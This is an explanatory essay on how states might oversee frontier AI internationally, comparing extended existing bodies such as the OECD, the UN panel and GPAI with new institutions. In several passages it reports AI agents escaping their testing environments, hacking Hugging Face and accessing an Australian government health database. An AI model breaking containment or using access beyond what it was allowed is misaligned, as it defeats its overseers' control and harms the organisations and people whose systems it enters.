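# International oversight of powerful AI: extending existing bodies or creating new ones

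## What oversight bodies exist and what is being decided

International oversight of frontier AI is the effort by governments to jointly assess the most capable AI systems, agree on rules for them, check that developers follow those rules, and respond when something goes wrong. Governments have not decided who should do this work. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members both to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to "explore creating an international institution".

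In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a dedicated institution for superintelligence, equivalent to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution faded within a year, because the problems looked too varied, and relations between the great powers too difficult, for any one body to manage. Although several narrower bodies have appeared since then, the idea of a dedicated institution has come back.

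### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing institutes, similarly describes frontier models as those with "cutting-edge capabilities". Examples are the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies whose chief executives briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Today's frontier models will be ordinary before long, so a rule that names particular models or specifies a particular size becomes outdated.

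*Oversight* here means that someone other than the developer assesses, sets rules for, checks and responds to the development and use of AI. A company's own testing before release is useful but doesn't count, whereas the work of an independent evaluator inside the company does if the evaluator controls what goes into the published findings. Such evaluators still largely depend on an invitation, which is why more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to let them in.

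A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that its member states have formally given it, and it can be narrow. UN members set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They asked its 40 experts for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research a year, and excluded military AI from the panel's work. This means the experts may describe a danger but may not prescribe a treaty against it.

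An *existing body* is an organisation, treaty system or standing forum that had members, procedures and a mandate before it took on frontier AI, such as the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich economies. A *new institution* is an international body that states create for AI, with its own mandate, members and staff, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. A *hybrid* is a new organ inside an existing organisation. The UN panel is a hybrid because it was created for AI, but the General Assembly appoints its members and the UN system supplies its secretariat.

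A *minilateral group* is a small group of states that cooperate without universal membership, such as the G7. When many arrangements cover one subject and none is in charge of the others, political scientists call them a *regime complex*. The usual example is climate, where nobody designed the system as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment's list of its parts includes the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, the Green Climate Fund, the World Bank and the G20.

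### Why oversight crosses borders

A handful of companies in two countries build the frontier AI used worldwide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Most governments, including those of many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the models their citizens and ministries rely on.

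AI developed in one country can also cause harm in another. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that plans and acts on its own towards a goal) had accessed a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses this incident alongside one from July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Even if Australia regulated every AI product sold there, it could still have little say over how an American company tests and contains its agents.

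The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the regulation to happen at home. Nearly all frontier developers answer to the US or Chinese government, so those two governments could in principle do most of the overseeing without an international body. Other states would then have to live with their decisions. Carnegie argues that these states need international rules as a backstop in case a government is unable or unwilling to regulate the companies under its jurisdiction. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, went further before the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said that individual countries cannot contain the risks at all.

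### The bodies active in late 2026

In the table below, "bind" means to impose a legal duty, and "inspect" means to examine a developer's models, records or premises by legal right. The figures for the OECD, the G7 process and the summits come from *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), which covers events up to mid-2025.

| Body | Members | Can it bind anyone? | Can it inspect anything? |
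|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | No | No; it reviews existing research |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies and civil society taking part | No; it is a forum for discussion | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Yes, all UN members; its September 2026 meeting on frontier AI was only a briefing | It has no inspectors for AI |
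| OECD | 38 states; 47 adherents to its AI recommendation | No, the recommendation is voluntary | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, plus a Friends Group that brings the total to 54 states and the EU | No, its code for developers is voluntary | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 states; its AI convention is open to others | Yes, states that ratify the convention | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | No | No; members can run joint tests |
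| AI summits | Varies with the host; 28 backers at Bletchley in 2023, over 60 in Paris in 2025 | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Its announced aims include no such power | Its announced aims include no such power |
| US–China channel | Two states | At most each other | No; it deals with incidents |

The table omits the European Union's AI Act because it is the law of one bloc, not a forum for states in general. Unlike anything in the table, the Act directly binds companies, which can be fined for breaking it.

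The Security Council has by far the strongest legal powers of these bodies, but the United States and China, which host the frontier developers, can each veto any attempt to impose obligations on them. The Council of Europe's convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and binds only states that choose to join. It therefore affects a frontier laboratory only through what the laboratory's own government has ratified and enacted.

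Most of what remains is *soft law*, meaning commitments that a state can drop without breaking any legal obligation. The G7 governments' Hiroshima texts allow jurisdictions to implement them in different ways. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse even the nonbinding statement from the 2025 Paris summit. The testing institutes come closest to inspecting models directly, but members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed) agreed in its *Mission Statement* (2024) to share domestic test results only "as appropriate".

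The memberships overlap more than talk of rival blocs suggests. Laos belongs to the G7's Friends Group and, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is a founder of the Shanghai organisation. Brazil adheres to the OECD recommendation, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists it among the Shanghai founders. Kazakhstan joined those founders in July, and its president signed the Finnish-hosted call in September. AI already has a regime complex (a set of overlapping institutions), which any new institution would join.

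### Four jobs

People who study the oversight of frontier AI usually divide it into separate functions. Natorski cites a 2023 mapping by Maas and Villalobos that sorted 47 proposals for international AI institutions along seven dimensions, from building scientific consensus to handling emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment uses four functions, which are scientific understanding, common standards, sharing AI's benefits, and collective security. Sharing benefits matters a great deal to poorer countries, but it is closer to development policy than to oversight. Collective security covers two tasks that require very different powers, checking that others keep their promises and responding when something has gone wrong. Oversight itself therefore has four functions: scientific assessment, standards, verification and incident response.

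Scientific assessment means establishing what frontier systems can do, what harm they might cause, and how certain those findings are. It requires experts whom their audience trusts, but no authority over anyone, so states have found it fairly easy to agree on, and the UN panel is already at work. Its weak point is a shortage of independent evidence. The panel synthesises others' research, and many safety assessments come from the companies that build the systems, according to *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), a UN News summary of the panel's first report. A new scientific body would face the same shortage unless states also gave it a right to see what companies do not publish.

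Standards give developers and regulators a shared way to decide how to measure a capability, what level of it is dangerous, and what a developer must do at that level. Many bodies already work on them. Dickinson counts more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide, which are fragmented, inconsistent and seldom tested to see whether they work. A new body could easily make this worse, which is a reason to use organisations that already have members and committees. But those organisations can be slow. The testing institutes finished their first best-practice guide in July 2026. It covers automated tests of language models and largely leaves agents to other publications. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institutes plan to produce guidance on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*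 (2026), a report from AISI, the British institute.

Verification means having someone other than the party concerned check that a commitment is being kept. No body in the table can do this for frontier AI. According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that states should cooperate on, among other things, evaluation and verification systems with which they could assess frontier capabilities. Whoever did this would need trained inspectors, access to models and probably to data centres, and the consent of the states where the developers are based. If governments gave the task to an existing organisation, they would still have to negotiate its powers, hire the staff and persuade the United States and China to agree. That is most of the work of creating a new body, so the choice between the two matters less than getting consent.

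Incident response covers reporting a failure or an attack, warning those who could be affected and, in serious cases, bringing governments together. Speed matters more than which countries belong. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid reporting and for secure channels on which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could pass on emerging threats. Some of this can be done without an organisation. Two governments can agree to call each other, and the United States and China have made a narrow deal of that kind. But a deal between those two gives Australia no right to a warning, and a wider system would have to cover targets like Australia's health database.

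The signatories of the September call also want someone to convene states when AI crosses a *capability threshold*, an agreed level of ability at which extra duties begin or governments must meet. Experts have to say what the levels mean, a standards body has to set them, and someone has to verify that a model has reached one. Without those steps, a body with the power to convene states, whether existing or new, would have no reliable way to know when to use it.

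A government can therefore favour different arrangements for different jobs without contradicting itself: the UN panel for the science, the OECD or the testing institutes for standards, a new inspectorate for verification, and direct lines for incidents. The Carnegie Endowment expected such a mixture, with some new institutions but, more commonly, wider mandates for existing ones. The risk is poor coordination. Inspectors might be unable to check compliance with the standards, or incident reports might never reach the scientists, and no single organisation would have a duty to fix these gaps.

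### When old and new run together

The choice between extending existing bodies and creating new ones is less stark than it sounds, because some bodies are hybrids and institutions change after they are founded. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a new institution, with 14 states and the EU, and grew to 29 members. Natorski describes how French and Canadian dominance, budget worries and an unclear mandate strained it, until in 2024 it deepened its existing ties to the OECD's work on AI. It has been both a new institution and part of an existing body, at different times. Mandates can also drift, though advocates of extending existing bodies tend to expect them to grow. The testing institutes launched their network in November 2024 to work on AI safety. Thirteen months later, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven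 forward*, they dropped "safety" from the name and turned to the science of measurement.

The next formal decisions are due at the UN in 2027. The Global Dialogue on AI will hold its second meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May, led by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the ambassadors must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance in time for a September review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI continue on their present terms. In their summary of the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, the chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities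 and institutional forms" of AI governance.

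## The argument for extending existing bodies

Most people who want to extend existing bodies agree that oversight of AI is inadequate today. They think governments should give existing organisations wider mandates, more capacity and better links to one another before founding new ones. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the present arrangement a weak regime complex because its bodies mostly work in isolation. They want a strong one, with aligned targets, routine sharing of information and a way to settle conflicts. They think new institutions could fill gaps, but only as a second priority.

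In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil (2023) proposed to the UN's technology envoy that each UN agency start AI work in its own field. Nabil, who worked at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed a general AI agency without a specific mandate. The Carnegie Endowment is more open to new bodies. In 2024 it found no international institution that governments could adapt to assess the science of AI, and thought they were more likely to need a new standing body. The UN's scientific panel has since taken on that work.

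In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) had earlier asked whether one organisation or many should govern AI. This is a slightly different question, because governments could centralise AI governance in an existing body such as the UN, and adding one small new body to the many that already exist would not centralise it. Still, the paper's criteria are useful for both questions, and later writers have relied on them.

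| Criterion | Which way it points | Example from history |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Towards one central body | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures |
| Efficiency and participation | Towards one central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, with separate meetings and reports, strain poorer states |
| Slowness and brittleness | Towards many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
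| Breadth against depth | Towards many bodies | Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum-shopping | Either way | Rich states moved intellectual property out of a UN development forum and eventually into the WTO |
| Coordination | Either way | Scattered trade agreements did merge into the WTO, but it took decades |

Cihon and colleagues did not pick a side. They warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and advised governments to watch first whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Almost seven years later, the record on filling gaps is discouraging, since no international body can verify anything about a frontier model.

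The case for extending existing bodies rests on five premises, and they are not equally good.

### Existing bodies can act sooner and at lower cost

An existing organisation already has staff, rules of procedure and a budget, whereas the founders of a new one have to negotiate all three. Negotiations get slower as more states join. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Talks about technology take longest when a few states have much more at stake than the rest and when companies know more than governments do, and both conditions apply to AI.

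The best evidence that existing bodies can act quickly comes from the G7 and the OECD. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, describe how the G7 took up AI in 2016 and passed the work to the OECD, which adopted its AI principles in May 2019. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them. In 2023 the G7 launched its Hiroshima process and adopted a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD then developed a system for companies to report how they were following the code, and none of these steps needed a treaty or a new secretariat.

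All of it is voluntary, though, and existing bodies are much slower when the task is harder. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014. Ten years later, the Carnegie Endowment considered a treaty to ban or severely limit them unrealistic. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI, a two-day forum with no negotiations, took 22 months to arrange. Member states agreed to it in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and held the first meeting in July 2026.

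The host's budget does not automatically cover the new work. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that the UN allocated no new regular funds to the Dialogue, which has to rely on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations.

Defenders can reply that a new organisation would need all this and a founding agreement too. This is true when the host's staff already know how to do the work. The OECD has run surveys and compiled indicators for decades, so adding AI to them costs little. But it has never inspected a data centre, and if governments gave it that job, they would save on payroll administration and office space but still have to find inspectors.

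### They already have members and legal standing

Nearly every state is a member of the UN, and Roberts and colleagues accept that an AI body founded there would have a strong democratic mandate from governments. Camelli and de Mooij call this universality the UN's comparative advantage. They add that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards.

The argument for extending existing bodies is weaker because those with broad membership tend not to be those with technical capacity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By March 2023 fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools meant to implement it, as Roberts and colleagues report, and the rest faced no consequences. The OECD has more expertise but far fewer members, and some states may ignore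 its work because they see it as a mostly European organisation. According to Camelli and de Mooij, existing international AI governance initiatives leave out 118 countries.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the G20 could commission AI work from the OECD, as it has done on international tax, so that the request would come from a more representative group than the OECD. They acknowledge obstacles, particularly China's preference for working through the UN. They cite the 2019 AI principles and China's growing engagement with the OECD in support of the idea.

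This could work well for indicators, country rankings and policy advice. It would not help much with overseeing a laboratory, because the G20 has no authority over developers that it could delegate to the OECD.

Legal standing has limits too. Members of the Council of Europe have historically been slow to ratify conventions like the one on AI. States that had no part in drafting earlier Council conventions have refused to join them and pressed for a UN process instead. Cihon and colleagues would call this a choice between breadth and depth, because a body will struggle to have both nearly universal membership and strict rules. A new institution would face the same choice. Existing membership is therefore a much greater advantage for an organisation that gives advice than for one that needs states to follow its rules.

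### Many AI harms fall in sectors that someone already governs

Nabil argues mainly that "AI risk" covers problems with little in common. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition in a country that mistreats dissidents is a human rights problem, and a poor country's lack of AI capacity is a development problem. Different diplomats handle each of these under different bodies of law, and a single agency would have to learn all these fields. Nabil proposes that the UN set up working groups to identify where AI matters in each field, then ask whether the responsible agency can handle it.

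The Carnegie Endowment reaches a similar view by comparing AI to electricity. It argues that a technology used in everything needs many sets of standards, so the goal should be to make existing institutions "as AI literate as possible, as soon as possible". By 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had started work on AI in nuclear safety and the World Health Organization on AI in health. Carnegie suggested that the International Civil Aviation Organization do the same for aircraft. Air safety experts are better placed than a new agency to judge an AI system in a cockpit, and banking supervisors have the same advantage in finance.

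The difficulty with relying on sector regulators is that a frontier model can do damage before it reaches any sector. Health regulators see the product a hospital buys, but not the training run that produced the model or the tests the developer ran on it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, no aviation, health or finance body had any reason to be watching.

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues had already listed cyberwarfare using AI, and machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. They also pointed out that a rule on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI at once. It is unclear which sector's regulator should write such a rule.

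Nabil allowed that future safety risks might require a new UN institution. But in 2023, he argued, the long-term risks seemed too uncertain and disputed, so it was better to begin with clearer problems. That argument was fair then but is weaker after the Hugging Face and Australian incidents. The premise is right about most uses of AI, including many uses of frontier models, but it does not cover how companies build and test those models.

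### Another body adds overlap and forum-shopping

Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025. Every additional forum gives governments and companies another chance to pick the one that suits them. Roberts and colleagues give the example of technical standards, where four international organisations have been active on AI and companies can choose among them.

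Strong states are best at moving an issue from one forum to another. The United States led most of the successful attempts, according to Cihon and colleagues. Small states and charities are at a disadvantage because they have less influence over the choice of forum and cannot afford to send people to all of them.

But the four standards bodies that overlap on AI are all decades old: the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and the International Telecommunication Union. They came to overlap by extending their existing work to AI, which is the policy this premise is supposed to support.

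Existing bodies can also work against one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol worsened a problem that another environmental treaty was meant to address. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what can happen when no central authority manages the overlap. Governments did amend the protocol, but only decades after adopting it.

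Supporters of existing bodies disagree about whether overlap is bad. Kerry and colleagues welcome some duplication because it lets governments try several approaches at once and keeps a single failure from bringing everything down. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further and advises readers to embrace it. If they are right, the complaint that a new institution would duplicate existing work is much weaker.

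Roberts and colleagues are more careful. They think it is harmful for several bodies to issue competing principles on the same question, and in those cases they want an expert body to set common goals. But they see no harm in diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons without consulting the people who write risk-management standards for businesses.

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, proposed a new UN body to coordinate AI standards. Kerry and colleagues recount that member states did not take up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and only called on standards organisations to collaborate. The worry about overlap is reasonable, but relying on existing bodies does not resolve it, because coordinating them would require either a new organisation or new powers for an old one.

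### States that refuse powers to old bodies will refuse them to a new one

The last premise concerns politics more than institutions. Roberts and colleagues describe two kinds of obstacle to cooperation. "First-order" obstacles come from rivalry between states. Each state sees AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and no higher authority can enforce the promises states make. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese delegate told the Security Council in 2023 that those restrictions undermined cooperation on AI. "Second-order" obstacles come from the institutions themselves, which have more participants than they once did, are hard to reform and have overlapping mandates. A well-designed new institution might avoid some of the second-order obstacles, but it would still face the rivalry between states.

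Supporters of a new agency often take the IAEA as their model. States founded it in 1957, but Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Cihon and colleagues similarly point out that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are powerful partly because the United States wanted them to be. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and creating a new organisation may not overcome that opposition.

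The prediction that governments would refuse to admit a new body's inspectors is persuasive, but it is an odd reason to prefer existing bodies because it applies to them equally. If the United States and China will not allow international inspectors into their laboratories, it makes no difference whether the inspectors work for the UN or a new organization. The only remaining argument is that, if governments are going to refuse, it is cheaper to find out before paying for a new headquarters.

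Contrary to the premise, a state's answer also often depends on the terms. A veto in the Security Council cannot stop other countries from signing a treaty among themselves. States sometimes agree in a small forum to terms they reject in a large one. Some scholars believe that the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate helped, because it won voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

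States were willing to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives some support to the case for new bodies. But they announced no power for it to bind or inspect anyone, as one would expect from the premise of the case for extending existing ones.

### The test case: the Global Partnership on AI

Governments have already founded one international body for AI and then folded it into an older organisation. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) is the most detailed account of what followed. Its author, Andrew Wyckoff, used to run the OECD's science and technology directorate, so his account is an insider's and not entirely impartial.

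At the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States backed the panel that Canada and France had proposed. The United States joined a year later as a founding member, on different terms. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the Trump administration wanted no association with climate science. It was based on the OECD's principles and the OECD hosted its secretariat, both of which Washington had supported. American officials also hoped to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. Canada and France won American membership by changing their proposal, which suggests that a refusal is not always final.

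The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) launched in 2020 with 15 founding members, and its structure soon caused problems. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They accepted the OECD as a convenient legal and administrative host, but put the substantive work under two centres, in Montreal and Paris, which oversaw the expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Other members had no clear way to contribute and felt that the organisation belonged to Canada and France.

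GPAI also struggled to raise money. Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's research centre. They can fund an international organisation, but GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat never had a dependable budget, staff turned over frequently, and GPAI lost its early momentum.

Members and experts also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many of the experts thought they had joined to recommend policy. The United States and several large European countries insisted that officials should make policy at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should build practical tools to implement it. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use.

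Meanwhile the OECD was building up its own AI programme. It ran one secretariat for that work and another for GPAI, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). The OECD programme produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents, and experts who wanted to see results gradually moved to it.

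In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) announced a merger that kept the GPAI name. In its official proposal, *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the OECD promised lower costs and less duplication. One OECD secretariat now serves the partnership under OECD rules, and all 44 members take part as equals, whether or not they belong to the OECD. New members need the consensus of existing ones, so a single country can keep another out. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo remain, and their own governments still fund them.

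Brookings concludes that a new body needs more than a good idea and political backing. It also needs a precise mandate, a role that no other body fills, and at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Brookings therefore advised the UN to convene existing bodies and repurpose one with a proven record instead of creating another.

GPAI is a single case and may not prove much. Next time, governments could share out control, settle the budget and agree on a purpose before they start. Having an existing host also did not prevent GPAI's problems, since the OECD had housed its secretariat from the start. The sums involved are small, and even Brookings says that $7 million a year is not a lot of money and that the hard part is taking it from other uses.

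GPAI was better at recruiting countries than the OECD's AI programme. It nearly doubled its membership in four years, and through the merger it brought in India, Brazil, Argentina, Singapore, Serbia and Senegal. The OECD programme was better at getting work done. Neither body tried to oversee a developer, so their experience is good evidence of the drawbacks of founding a research forum but little evidence of whether an inspectorate would work.

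### The comparison with internet governance

More recently, Komaitis (2026) used the example of the internet to argue against a new global institution. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* responds to the call for control of frontier AI that Finland's president helped lead in September. Komaitis supports the call's demands for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and incident reporting, but has doubts about the proposed institution.

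No single organisation runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let networks exchange data, regional registries hand out the numerical addresses, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Each has a narrow job, and the system grew as problems came up.

Computer security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. A coordination centre for computer emergencies followed, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 they gained a forum for sharing information across borders, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

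Komaitis wants the same for AI, with many competent institutes that use comparable methods and share their findings. A researcher in Nairobi, testing a model in a local language, may notice a fault that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would need common standards, accreditation, secure ways to share sensitive information, and what Komaitis calls "pathways to controlled model access".

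This is a good argument for having many bodies instead of one, but it gives little reason to prefer existing ones. The IETF, ICANN and FIRST were all new organisations, founded for the internet. Governments already had the International Telecommunication Union, but the internet's engineers built their own institutions. Someone who followed this precedent closely might conclude that AI needs several new bodies with narrow mandates.

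Kerry and colleagues also like the comparison, but they note that an American government agency appointed ICANN's first board. ICANN only later became accountable to the internet's users and operators at large, so its early authority was less dispersed than the model implies. They also warn that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet afterwards, which is an uncomfortable precedent for frontier AI.

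Komaitis concedes that AI is a very different technology with "a far more concentrated architecture", and says that the lesson is to build expertise where it is needed and connect it, without copying the internet's institutions. But this difference weakens the argument more than Komaitis acknowledges. A university's incident-response team could examine the university's own infected computers, whereas an institute in Nairobi can test any model a company has released but cannot examine an unreleased model, or the logs of an agent that escaped during testing, unless the company or its government allows it. Access to models is one item on Komaitis's list, and most of the others depend on it for frontier AI.

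AI laboratories also lack the incentive that led network operators to follow the IETF's standards without an inspector. An operator who ignored those standards could not exchange traffic with everyone else, but a laboratory that ignores a common evaluation standard can still sell its model.

Komaitis recommends a network for systems too complex and distributed to govern from one centre. The use of AI fits that description, and a network of institutes could do a great deal to oversee it. But to inspect the American and Chinese companies that develop frontier models, the institutes would need legal rights that only Washington and Beijing can readily grant. The institutes have no more power to demand those rights than the OECD does.

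## The argument for creating a new institution

People who want a new institution first point out that existing bodies can't examine a frontier developer's models without an invitation. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight functions that governments might need to perform together, from safety research to controlling the chips and data that go into a model. They found international bodies performing only a few of them. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so people in the industry saw a gap, as its critics did.

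They left open whether new or existing organisations should fill it. Supporters of a new body have to show that founding one would work better than enlarging an existing one, and they rely on four premises to do so.

### No existing body has the job of checking developers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company alone decided not to release it widely. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator had the authority to demand that decision, and no government could have stopped a release.

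Two months later, in June, the Trump administration did step in. It effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month.

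Opponents of a new agency can therefore say that national governments can check developers when they want to, but supporters reply that governments may not keep wanting to. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that under this commitment each company's board oversees its audits, and no government body collects the results or punishes violations. The administration had gone from restricting models to endorsing self-regulation in about three months, and its decisions during that time had affected users in every country.

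Ho and colleagues give a more general reason for doubting national regulators. A state gains a great deal from developing AI quickly, while some of the harm falls on others, so it has an incentive to regulate too little.

Hardly anyone disputes that the gap exists, but governments could fill it by adding an inspectorate to an existing organisation. The gap alone therefore doesn't justify a new institution, and the argument also needs its other premises.

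### Old mandates are hard to change

The UN's two AI bodies have narrow mandates. The scientific panel may not prescribe policy, and the organisers of the Global Dialogue did not intend it to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. The General Assembly would have to rewrite either body's mandate to turn it into an inspectorate, and most of the Assembly's 193 members have no frontier developer to inspect.

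The UN is also short of money. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the Trump administration's funding cuts have hit the organisation hard. If the UN hired AI inspectors, they would compete for money with work it already struggles to pay for.

The objection to a new agency is that it would depend on the same governments for its powers and budget. The Global Partnership on AI was a new body, but it never had a dependable budget. In 2024 France's national AI commission recommended launching a World AI Organisation at the Paris summit, with binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The summit ended with a nonbinding statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom rejected.

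Supporters can answer that the founders of a new body can choose their partners. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier states, or of like-minded states with the right expertise, could deal with urgent risks first. Other states may then adopt the group's standards without joining. Many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest. But a small group may find it harder to recruit the states it left out.

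This reply works as an argument against using the UN, but much less well against using the OECD or the G7, which are already small. A new body could improve on them by having a charter that includes majority voting and a right of inspection from the start. States that dislike those terms can stay out, whereas in an organisation that works by consensus they could block the terms for everyone.

### The work needs scarce experts, secrecy and access to unreleased models

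An evaluator with deep access to an unreleased model could copy it or learn enough to build something similar. Ho and colleagues expect developers to resist giving such access and worry that it could spread dangerous technology. They propose restricting membership, keeping information in separate compartments, and matching each researcher's access to the task. Researchers can test for dangerous capabilities through an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model. Those who study how a model works inside need its weights, the numbers that training produces, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

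Even the companies find it difficult to keep such secrets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Leading states are much harder to stop. An agency that held several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target than any single developer, and if nearly every government could send staff to it, developers would have good reason to refuse to share their secrets.

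A new organisation would have to recruit from the existing pool of experts. Ho and colleagues worry that an international research project could draw safety researchers away from AI laboratories, where they are closest to the systems they are trying to make safe. They suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. National testing institutes have also hired evaluators already, and Belfield proposes building an agency from cooperation among these institutes instead of starting from nothing.

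This premise is a good reason to want a specialised organisation with vetted staff and restricted membership. It counts strongly against handing inspections to a large UN forum but little against the testing institutes, which could grow into such an organisation if governments gave them legal powers.

### AI moves faster than inherited procedures

Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. International standard-setting is slow, so a committee can spend its time on rules that are no longer needed and miss the systems that need regulating.

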